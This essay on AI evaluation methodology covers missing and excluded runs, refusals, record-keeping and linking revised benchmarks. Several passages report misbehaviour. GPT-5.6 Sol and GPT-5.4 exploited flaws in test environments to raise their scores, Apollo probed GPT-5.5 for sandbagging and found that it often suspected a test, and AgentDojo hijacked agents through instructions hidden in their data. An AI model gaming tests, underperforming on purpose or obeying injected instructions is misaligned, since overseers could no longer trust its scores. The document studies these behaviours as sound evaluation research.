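Medical statisticians have long dealt with missing results, because patients drop out of trials. *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data* (Jakobsen, Gluud and colleagues, 2017) describes three possibilities. Results are missing completely at random if the reason they are missing is unrelated to the result, as when a power cut stops whatever is running. They are missing at random if the reason depends only on things the researcher recorded, such as the length of the task. They are missing not at random if, even among tasks of the same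 recorded length, the ones the model would have failed are more likely to go missing. Researchers cannot tell the last two cases apart from the data, because they would need the missing results to do so.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats responses lost to safety refusals, slow connections and rate limits as missing completely at random because the causes lie outside the model. That assumption may be reasonable for rate limits, but a filter that blocks questions by subject does not remove them at random.

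Evaluators can sometimes justify leaving runs out. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what influences models' behaviour, lost about 6% of its samples. The authors considered how this could bias their results, for example if a particular action by the model crashed the test environment. They could check for this only because they had kept the error messages. A scan of the messages found that over 95% came from outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch an access key. The errors also came in bursts during which every new run failed. Most of these runs had therefore probably stopped before the model wrote anything, so its behaviour could not have determined which ones failed.

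### How far the missing runs could move a score

Suppose an evaluator gives M 200 tasks, once each. M passes 120 and fails 40, and the other 40 runs are missing. If she drops the missing runs, she reports 120 out of 160, or 75%. But M's score on the full set is

(120 + 40x) / 200

where x is the share of the missing tasks that M would have passed. If x is 0, the score is 60%, and if x is 1, it is 80%. Without an assumption about x, she can say only that the score lies between 60% and 80%. The width of this range always equals the share of runs that are missing, here 20%.

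More data of the same kind does not reduce the uncertainty caused by missing runs. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that this uncertainty is separate from sampling error. To apply the result to other tasks of the same kind, the evaluator has to add sampling error at both ends of the range, which widens it to about 53–86%. With 2,000 tasks and a fifth of the runs missing, the range would still be about 58–82%.

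She can narrow the range with further assumptions. Suppose all 40 missing runs were on long tasks. M passed 8 of the 20 long tasks it finished and 112 of the 140 short ones. An older model completed all 200 tasks and passed 110, including 10 of the 40 that M did not finish.

| Assumption about the 40 missing tasks | M's score on all 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 60–80% |
| M would have passed them as often as the tasks it finished | 75% |
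| M would have passed them no more often than the tasks it finished | 60–75% |
| M would have passed them as often as the long tasks it finished | 68% |
| M would have passed them no more often than the long tasks it finished | 60–68% |
| M would have passed at least as many as the older model | 65–80% |

An evaluator who drops the missing runs and reports 75% as M's score on the whole set makes the second assumption, perhaps without realising it. If the missing runs timed out, ARC Prize's experience suggests that M would have done worse on those tasks than on the rest, so the 60–75% range is easier to defend. The 68% estimate allows for task length, but it relies on only 20 finished long tasks, which may have been easier than the unfinished ones. The last assumption is plausible if M is clearly stronger overall, although newer models sometimes fail tasks that older ones pass.

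Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while strong assumptions invite dispute. He also thinks researchers feel pressure to assume more than they can defend, because their colleagues and the public reward definite answers.

Even a wide worst-case range can show which of two models did better. The older model scored 55%, so M did better on these tasks even if it would have failed all 40 missing ones. If the older model had scored 65%, the evaluator could not have said which was better without a further assumption. The usual objection to worst-case ranges is that they are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran used them for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up for this reason.

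If both models have missing runs, Jakobsen and colleagues suggest two extreme calculations. The first counts all of one model's missing runs as successes and all of the other's as failures, and the second does the reverse. If both calculations favour the same model, the missing runs do not affect the conclusion. Their rules of thumb for clinical trials are that researchers can often ignore gaps below about 5% if the missing patients are not unusual, and should usually use results with more than 40% missing only to generate hypotheses. The 5% rule can fail when models have close scores, since a 4% gap could reverse the order of two models that are two points apart.

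### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators also create gaps when they discard runs they do not trust. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting flaws in the test environment or by using methods the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treated these runs.

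| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Beyond 270 hours | Not given |

METR endorsed none of these figures because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Counting every cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. But any runs in which the reviewers missed the cheating still count as successes.

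When METR dropped the runs in which the model found a flaw in the test, it had no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting those runs as successes treats finding a flaw as solving the task, and it gives an estimate far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its suite unreliable.

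In the 200-task example, counting the missing runs first as failures and then as successes gives the lowest and highest possible scores. The same method may not give the lowest and highest possible time horizons, because a time horizon can fall when failures on short tasks become successes, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. So 11.3 hours is not a guaranteed minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol, even if METR detected every case of cheating.

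The time horizon data alone could not support a conclusion about risk, but METR reached one using benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, so METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research.

METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who repeats tasks with more explicit rules would have to report those runs separately, because the new wording slightly changes the test.

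### Refused questions and the two scores for Fable 5

On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback and 94th without it. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because few of its tasks triggered the filters. A reader who saw only the index would not know how much refusals affected the results on science questions.

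The 93.18% score indicates what a user can expect from Fable 5 with the fallback turned on, and the 55.56% score is how often Fable 5, with its filters, answers correctly by itself. Neither score measures how much science the model knows, because the refused items are missing data for that question. The lower limit is 55.56%, and the upper limit is at least 93.18%, since Fable 5 might have known every answer that Opus 4.8 supplied.

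The two scores also give a minimum for Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% and got at least 89% of those right. The filters had selected these questions by subject, so the 89% figure may not apply to the rest.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed would not resolve the issue, because the public cannot use that version. This is a good reason not to use such a score when choosing a product, but the score would still help someone assess the danger of a user getting past the filters, as Amazon's researchers did.

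By September 2026, Vals AI was also publishing the number of affected tasks for some benchmarks. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks on SRE Bench. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. Without the filters, its score on all 262 tasks could have been between 11% and 85%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks, the same calculation gives a range of 79% to 88%.

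Some benchmarks count every refusal as a wrong answer. *JMed48k* (2026), which uses questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, does this so that all models have the same number of scored questions and none can raise its accuracy by declining hard ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) does so because its questions are basic and harmless, and its authors think a model should not refuse them. The paper also lists the causes of all 5,823 failed runs: 95% were wrong answers, 3% refusals, 2% answers cut off by the output limit and 0.1% faults in the evaluation software.

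The same rule is harder to defend when the evaluator's software or the hosting service may have caused the failure. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave zero to all 860 failed responses in one set of 36,227. Safety guardrails caused the 47 failures by Fable 5. Another 757 came from Ministral Reasoning, whose records contained token codes but no readable answer. The zeros are reasonable for measuring whether that setup produced a usable answer, but they are poor evidence of how well the model analyses literature.

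### Reporting the gaps

An evaluator should account for every run she planned, explain why any are missing, decide in advance how to treat each kind of missing run, and report the result under every treatment she could reasonably defend. In the 200-task example, suppose that 25 of the 40 missing runs reached the token limit, 10 ended in refusals and 5 stopped when her server crashed. The right way to treat each group depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

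| Question | Token limit reached (25) | Refused (10) | Server crashed (5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does M, as served, complete these tasks within the limit? | Failure | Failure | Unknown | 60–62.5% |
| How often could M complete them within the limit if it never refused? | Failure | Unknown | Unknown | 60–67.5% |
| How often could M complete them with no limit and no refusals? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 60–80% |

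The evaluator can also plan the work so that missing results bias the evaluation less. If she runs the tasks in random order and runs out of time or money, the tasks she never started will be a random subset. If she counts missing results by cause every day, she can repeat the crashed runs before access ends.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran out of money partway through one task, when Claude Sonnet had judged only 44 of 260 comparisons and Claude Opus 170. Both counts were below the study's minimum sample size, so they published no main estimate for either model on that task. They disclose that they set this minimum about 70 minutes after saving the first judge's results, so it was not strictly fixed in advance.

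They also separate refusals from replies that their software could not read. An unreadable reply counts against a judge's consistency, but a refusal does not, because the judge gave no verdict. To show how much this choice matters, they repeat the comparison using only the items that every judge answered, and again with every refusal counted as an inconsistency.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) is a small example of the whole procedure. Epstein tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, once with the relevant rule supplied and once without, for a total of 7,952 planned results. He explains all 38 missing results. He discarded 28 because the rule supplied for one question was out of date. The scorer could not read six replies, three calls timed out, and the provider rejected one call for exceeding a rate limit.

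Epstein excluded the unreadable replies but also reported the effect of counting them as wrong. Without the rule supplied, Fable 5 scored 82.2% on 135 questions, and two further replies were unreadable. The score falls to 81.0% if those two are counted as wrong, and would have been 82.5% if both had been right. That difference is much smaller than the sampling error, which gives an interval of 74.9–87.8%. Counting them as wrong seems the better default, since the model produced the replies and a clinic's software might not have been able to read them either.

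One of the rules Epstein set in advance proved too strict. His program does not report whether the leading model meets the accuracy threshold while any result is missing, so he had to apply the rule by hand. He also left out Qwen 3.8 27B because 67 of its 284 replies were empty and any score would have been based on a biased subset. He could instead have published a worst-case range, but it would have been about 24 points wide, too wide to separate the model from most of the others.

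## Keeping records that allow a later check

A reader can recalculate a score with the missing runs treated differently only if the evaluator kept a list of those runs. The evaluator has to save most such records during testing, because no one can recreate them after the model is withdrawn.

### What readers can check without the model

A reader who has the model's saved answers and the correct answers can rescore an evaluation, restore runs that the evaluator excluded, or recalculate the confidence interval with related tasks grouped together. A reader who also has the transcripts can look for reasons the score might be misleading.

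Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found a large problem in τ-Bench Airline by analysing logs. The benchmark has 50 customer service tasks in which an agent must talk to a simulated customer, look up and change bookings, and follow a policy document. The team had logs from 13 models and started with tasks that almost every model failed, especially those where the stronger models did worse. Judge models then read the prompt, the transcript and the official answer, without seeing the original grade, and decided whether the agent should have passed. Finally, the team checked each task by hand.

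Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the agent's policy document, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The study's main score was the share of tasks that a model passes on all of five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models averaged 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Dropping tasks that models fail will raise any average, so the corrected score depends on the accuracy of the manual check. However, another team had already found many of the same faults.

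The transcripts also showed a difference between models that the scores did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer about four times as often. Although OpenAI has since retired GPT-4 Turbo, anyone with the logs can still check this comparison.

Reading transcripts can also lower a score. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Reviewers could not have made this correction from a list of passes and failures alone.

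Software can now do much of the work of reading transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a judge model to analyse 2,184 transcripts from 48 combinations of model and scaffold. These tools still need the original transcripts. For example, *Transect* (2026), a package that summarises long agent runs, can regenerate a report with excerpts only if someone has kept them.

### What is lost with the model

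Researchers cannot use saved records to answer a question that needs a new response from the model. If all 200 invoices in the example were in dollars, M's answers do not show how it would have handled a mixture of currencies.

A reader of the records also cannot rerun the test with better elicitation. OpenAI reports that in a cyberattack test by AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. If AISI had lost access after testing only the smaller budget, its transcripts could have shown which runs hit the limit, but not how many would have succeeded with more tokens.

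Testing rival explanations usually requires the model as well as the records. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a context where high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so Apollo found little sign that it would underperform on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in a comparison condition. It is therefore possible that GPT-5.5 answered honestly because it suspected a test. To test this, an evaluator would have to make the scenario less like a test and run the model again. Kirgis and colleagues advise against drawing causal conclusions from logs without an experiment of this kind.

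### The Inspect Evals census

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined how often public records are good enough to reconstruct a published result. They studied Inspect Evals, a large community collection of evaluations for Inspect, a testing framework developed by AISI and Meridian Labs. They started with 129 candidates from a fixed version of the collection and excluded five under rules set in advance. For each of the other 124, they searched the code and the linked papers, documentation and data for the evidence behind a published claim, such as which model scored highest.

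Only 14 of the 124 evaluations had enough linked evidence. For 47 of the other 110, Qin and Tong could not match the public files to one version of the evaluation and its results. Another 35 had no saved outputs from different models on the same tasks, and nine lacked the judge model's decisions. Twelve had other problems, such as an unclear measure or no rule for unfinished runs. The remaining seven came from a separate random sample of ten evaluations and had similar gaps.

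The missing records would often have taken up little space. MMIU tests models on 11,698 questions about images. Its public materials included a dataset of about 25.5 GB but not the answers of the models it compared. A list of those answers with question numbers would have been enough for a later check. The documentation for a set of 78 hacking puzzles gave total scores for two models and included a note that a third, a Gemini model, had stopped after 42 puzzles. Without results for each puzzle, a reader cannot compare the three models on the puzzles they all attempted.

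In many cases the test code was available, so someone could have run it on a current model. Qin and Tong did not count this as reconstructing the claim, because a new run produces new evidence. Running MMIU today would show how well today's models do but not whether the published ranking followed from the earlier models' answers. Rerunning the earlier models would not settle that either, because they could give different answers the second time.

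The figure of 14 out of 124 describes one version of one collection, which exists mainly to distribute runnable tests, so it is not a rate for the whole field. Some evaluators may also have private logs that Qin and Tong could not see. However, Angermeir's team found similar gaps in software engineering papers.

The standard was also fairly lenient. TheAgentCompany, a test of simulated office work, was one of the 14 that met it, with a table of rounded scores for 34 tasks. Readers can use that table to rank the models in different ways, but they cannot check whether the scorer marked each task correctly, because the raw outputs are missing.

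### Which conclusions survive a different scoring rule

Readers who have the results for individual tasks can check which conclusions depend on the scoring rule. Qin and Tong demonstrate this with AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. AgentDojo was not among the 124 because they had already audited it. The table shows the share of attacks counted as successful under each of five rules, all applied to the same saved results. Qin and Tong accepted two of the rules for their main analysis and treated the other three as disputed.

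| Scoring rule | Status | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Accepted | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| All saved runs | Accepted | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Average of task groups, weighted equally | Disputed | 1.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Only runs where the agent completed the user's task | Disputed | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| Worst task group only | Disputed | 3.8% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

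Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the safest model under every rule. Gemini 2.0 Flash is safer than GPT-4o mini under the first three rules and less safe under the last two. A reader who accepts only the first two rules can therefore rely on the whole ranking, but one who also takes the disputed rules seriously can rely only on Claude's first place. The fourth rule might suit a company that worries about unnoticed attacks, since a user whose task was completed has less reason to suspect an attack.

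The results also show why Gemini's rate differs between the first two rules. The published rule counts 629 runs, of which 131 were successful attacks. Counting all saved runs gives 134 successful attacks in 949 runs, so the extra 320 runs added only three. For the other two models, both rules use the same 629 runs.

Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, according to the model dates Dong and colleagues collected. Outsiders can no longer repeat the attacks on either model, but they can still test new scoring rules on the saved results.

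Qin and Tong describe the method formally. D is the saved evidence, F is the set of scoring rules a reader is willing to accept, and q is her question, such as which model is safest. For each rule f in F, she calculates the scores V(f; D) and uses them to answer q. The set of possible answers is

I = {q(V(f; D)) : f in F}

The conclusion holds if the set I contains only one answer. Accepting more rules can add answers to I but never remove any, so a reader should decide which rules she accepts before she sees how they affect the ranking. The method does not account for sampling error, so a model can come first under every rule because the chosen tasks happened to favor it, though a gap as large as 1% against 21% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

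AgentDojo was chosen deliberately, and its stable winner may be unusual. Three of the ten randomly sampled evaluations could be reconstructed, and in all three the winner changed with the scoring rule. In TheAgentCompany, a run with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36% against 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 when partly completed tasks earned credit. When only full completion counted, Sonnet 4 won by five tasks to four. Three evaluations are too few to estimate how often this happens.

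Results for individual questions can also reveal a problem with the test itself. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. One of its tests, bAbI Task 15, is meant to measure simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily fears. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, questions with the same answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The scores seem to depend partly on which animal a model tends to name, a pattern that the total scores could not have revealed.

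### A minimum record

The following record is enough for most of these checks if the evaluator also keeps the correct answers and states exactly how she calculated the published score.

| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Seeing what the model received and sending the same text to another model |
| Raw outputs, including tool calls and any visible reasoning | Rescoring answers and looking for cheating or faulty tasks |
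| Run identifiers | Matching each output to its model, task and attempt, and finding missing or duplicate runs |
| Dates and times | Comparing odd results with known outages or changes by the provider |
| Settings, including token and time limits | Checking whether a setting could explain the result |
| Scaffold and scorer versions | Rerunning the same scorer and ruling out changes in the software |
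| Judge decisions, with the judge's name, version and instructions | Checking grades by hand after the judge model is retired |
| Failures, with error messages | Recalculating the score with missing runs treated differently |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Restoring excluded runs to see whether the conclusion changes |

The benchmark, the scaffold and the provider can each add instructions to a prompt, so the evaluator should save the complete text she sent as well as the template. When she tests an agent, she may also need to save the final state of the computer it worked on. The scorer for AgentBench, another test in the census, runs scripts on that computer to see whether the agent succeeded, so the agent's written answer is not enough to check the score.

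A common format makes it easier to combine records from different evaluators. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides such a format, software that converts existing results to it, and a public collection of results.

For hosted models, Dong and colleagues propose four more items:

1. The platform and interface used, including any memory, search or tools.
2. Whether the model is still available, its retirement date if the provider has announced one, and the date the author looked this up.
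3. A plan for how others can check the work after the model is retired.
4. The number of requests and tokens, and the approximate cost.

They compared their list with four existing reporting standards. None asked about a model's retirement status or for a plan after retirement.

An author can meet the third requirement by releasing the raw outputs, by naming an open-weight substitute and reporting its score, or by stating that exact replication will be impossible. Readers can recheck the original result from records only if they have the raw outputs. With a substitute, they can test whether the finding extends to another model. Reviewers should therefore ask for the outputs unless the author has a good reason to withhold them.

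Storage is rarely a good reason not to keep full records. Dong and colleagues illustrate the checklist with an imaginary study that makes 45,000 requests to a GPT-4o snapshot, each with about 60 input tokens and 10 output tokens. At roughly four characters per token, all the prompts and answers would take up about 13 megabytes. Transcripts of long agent runs are much larger, but storing them still costs far less than producing them.

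### Records that cannot be published in full

Some records contain private test questions, a developer's confidential information, or dangerous material such as working attack code. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the conflict that arises when one side needs information for the evaluation that the other side wants to keep secret. If the provider has agreed to store nothing, as METR requires for its private tasks, the evaluator's log may be the only copy.

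| Method | Who can check the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Nobody can reverse it, and developers may train on the questions |
| Access for vetted reviewers | People the evaluator or developer admits | Other readers have to trust the reviewers |
| Deposit with a third party | Whoever the terms admit, now or later | The holder must be trustworthy and stay in existence |
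| Published hash | Nobody until the evaluator shares the file | It does not show that the contents are true or complete |

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing test questions can reduce contamination, because developers can filter them out of their training data and outsiders can check whether they did. This depends on developers doing the filtering, so it is a weak argument for releasing a private test that an evaluator wants to reuse. The paper also accepts delaying release and withholding some questions.

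An evaluator can publish the score for each task under an ID number, without the question and answer. Readers could then recalculate the confidence interval or compare models on the same tasks, but they could not check whether the answers were scored correctly.

Vetted reviewers can read the transcripts and check the scoring without making the contents public. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo see its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. The arrangement is more convincing if someone other than the developer chooses the reviewers and if the reviewers can publish their disagreements.

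Depositing records with a third party protects them if the evaluator closes down or loses interest. The deposit can also have a release date or condition. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes depositing the models themselves and releasing them once public models are ahead on every risk being tracked. The same condition could work for logs of an ordinary cyber test. It would be less suitable for instructions for making a pathogen, because these may stay dangerous however far other models advance.

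A related method, double-blind evaluation, lets an evaluator keep her questions private without relying on the provider's promise to delete them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which Google and several outside organisations tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure computing environment that hid the weights from the evaluator and the questions from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* mentions an earlier trial by Anthropic and AISI in 2024, which used the old public model GPT-2. Later readers still need the logs and the exact model version, which Google's announcement does not give.

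**Published hashes.** Suppose the researcher calculates a hash of the file containing M's 200 saved answers on the last day of access and publishes it with a timestamp from an independent service. Two years later, she gives the file to a reviewer, who calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed since that day.

A match does not prove that M wrote the answers, because she could have made them up before calculating the hash. She could also have run M five times and saved only the best run. To make selection harder, she can publish a hash of her plan, including the number of runs, before the first run. *PRML*, an individual's funding proposal, sets out a standard way to do this for details such as the dataset, the measure and the pass mark. A hashed plan shows what she decided beforehand, but it cannot reveal runs she kept secret.

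A hash also hides a file's contents only if they are hard to guess. If a file contains only a score from 0 to 200, anyone can hash all 201 possibilities and find the one that matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it. She must then keep that exact file, because changing a single character produces a different hash.

Hashes are useful for findings that are dangerous to publish now but will later be safe. The commentary *Phase Shift* notes that Anthropic used SHA-3, a standard hash function, in its report on software vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic could publish the details of each flaw after a fix is available, and readers could use the hash to confirm that it had written them down earlier. The hash would not show how much of the work the model did by itself.

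*Safety cases we can check together* suggests a stronger method, a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced particular outputs. The proof would not reveal the weights, but the developer would need to have kept them and be willing to cooperate. An evaluator without that help can publish the score for each task, deposit the transcripts with a third party, and publish a separate hash for each transcript. A reviewer could then verify one transcript without seeing the rest, and could tell from the number of hashes if any transcripts were missing from the deposit.

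## Comparing a retired model with newer ones

Good records let a reader check a retired model's score, but most readers also want to compare it with the scores of newer models. This comparison is simple only while the test stays the same. Evaluators replace faulty or easy tasks, adopt new software and change the scorer, and they cannot run the revised test on a model they can no longer access. The retired model's score may then differ from a newer model's because of changes to the test rather than differences between the models.

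Evaluators sometimes revise a test and drop older models from it on the same day. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) records that on 8 July 2026 the Android team moved its benchmark to a new framework and archived six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two GPT OSS models. Someone could have run Sonnet 4.5 on the new framework until its retirement in November, and anyone can still run the GPT OSS models because their weights are public.

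### METR's revised task suite

METR had this problem in January 2026, when it revised the suite it uses to estimate time horizons. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, and at the same time moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect.

METR had published horizons for 33 models under the old version but re-estimated only 14. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. Before gpt-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview were withdrawn, METR had run both on the new tasks, though still in Vivaria.

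The table gives the 50% time horizons of seven models under both versions.

| Model | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

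Comparing o3's old estimate with GPT-5's new one makes GPT-5's horizon appear 2.3 times as long. The ratio is 1.5 if both estimates come from the old version and 1.8 if both come from the new version.

The older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, so measured progress became faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raised yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, although no model had changed. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, which may explain a little of the difference. METR thinks the main reason is the new tasks' slightly different mix of difficulty.

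The new figure of 131 days lies inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but the change is more surprising than this overlap suggests. The interval shows how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

To keep a trend going back to 2019, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days. This is weak evidence that the two sets of estimates can be combined, because the three earliest points are identical in the old and new trends. If those models had also scored lower on the new tasks, as the GPT-4 versions did, the true trend would be steeper. The error may be small, since METR added no tasks to its set of very short ones, which probably matter most for such weak models. METR marks the three old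 estimates on its graph, and its live page still offers both versions of the data.

METR has since revised these January figures. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR could apply the correction to retired models too, because the correction required only their saved results.

### Separating the tasks from the software

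METR changed the tasks and the software together, so the change in a model's horizon could come from either. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. The figures below are in minutes, and those for the new tasks in Inspect differ slightly from METR's main results for the same models.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
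|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not run | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not run | 320 |

Changing the tasks affected o3's horizon more than changing the software from Vivaria to Inspect. The new tasks raised its horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. Moving to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones.

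The move to Inspect lowered horizons on the old tasks by an average of about 6% across all five models, which supports METR's view that the software explains a relatively small part of the revision. But the effect varied widely by model, from a fall of about a third for GPT-4o to a rise of about a third for Sonnet 4.5. When METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them.

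METR ran the March 2023 GPT-4 in Vivaria both times, so a change of software cannot explain that model's 35% fall. A change of software may explain part of the November version's 57% fall. METR did not report GPT-5 on both systems, so it is unknown how much of its 55% rise came from the new tasks.

### Building a bridge before a model retires

Educational testing has a similar problem when students sit different versions of an exam. Testers usually link the versions through questions that appear in both or through people who took both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies this solution to AI benchmarks. For AI models, the link is a set of shared tasks or shared models.

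Shared tasks can help even if nobody planned for the retirement. METR kept 155 of its 170 old tasks and left 102 of them unchanged, assuming all the edited tasks were among those it kept. Anyone with the results for each task could compare a retired model with a newer one on those 102. The comparison would leave out the new long tasks, and a different scaffold could still distort it.

*Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, describes a method that also uses the new tasks. The method estimates each task's difficulty from the results of a group of reference models. When an evaluator adds tasks, she estimates their difficulty but keeps the earlier estimates fixed, so old and new results stay on one scale.

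If the evaluator knows a retirement date in advance, she can use shared models:

1. **Keep the old version runnable.** This includes the tasks, the scaffold and the scorer.
2. **Choose the bridge models.** They should range from weak to strong and include some open-weight models that will remain available.
3. **Run both versions on every bridge model before the first retirement date.** If the scaffold has changed as well as the tasks, run some models on all four combinations, as METR did.
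4. **Calculate each model's shift.** Check whether weak and strong models shift by different amounts.
5. **Adjust the scores of models that took only the old version.** Report the original score, the adjusted score and the uncertainty of the adjustment.

Suppose model M scored 65% on the 200 invoices and has since been retired. The evaluator then replaces the invoices with a new set, and a newer model, N, scores 67% on it. She has also run four other models on both sets.

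| Bridge model | Old invoices | New invoices | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43% | −7 |
| B | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| C | 70% | 62% | −8 |
| D | 80% | 76% | −4 |

The average shift is −6 points, so M would probably have scored about 59% on the new invoices. N's lead is therefore about 8 points instead of 2.

The four shifts differ, so M's own shift might not have been exactly −6. If s is the standard deviation of the shifts and k is the number of bridge models, a 95% range for the shift of one more model is

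average shift ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here s is 1.8 and t, a multiplier that allows for the small number of models, is 3.18. The margin is 6.5 points, which puts M's score on the new invoices between about 52% and 66%. N still seems better, but only just, and random variation in N's own run adds uncertainty. With eight bridge models and the same spread, the margin would fall to about 4.6 points.

An evaluator who used only the uncertainty of the average shift would get a margin of 2.9 points. That is too narrow, because M's shift might have differed from the average.

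### When a constant shift is a bad assumption

The average shift is misleading if the size or direction of the shift depends on how strong the model is. Across the seven METR models in the first table, the average change in time horizon (calculated on a logarithmic scale) was −4%, but no model's change was close to that. Time horizons fell by an average of 48% for the two GPT-4 versions and rose by an average of 23% for the five stronger models.

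An evaluator could use this pattern to adjust the horizon of Claude Opus 4.1, which METR put at 114 minutes under the old version and did not re-estimate. Applying the 23% increase gives 140 minutes, and the formula above, applied to logarithms, gives a range of 89 to 220 minutes. Uncertainty in the old estimate would widen this range. None of the seven models had an old horizon between 9 and 56 minutes, so these data are of little use for a retired model whose horizon was, for example, 20 minutes.

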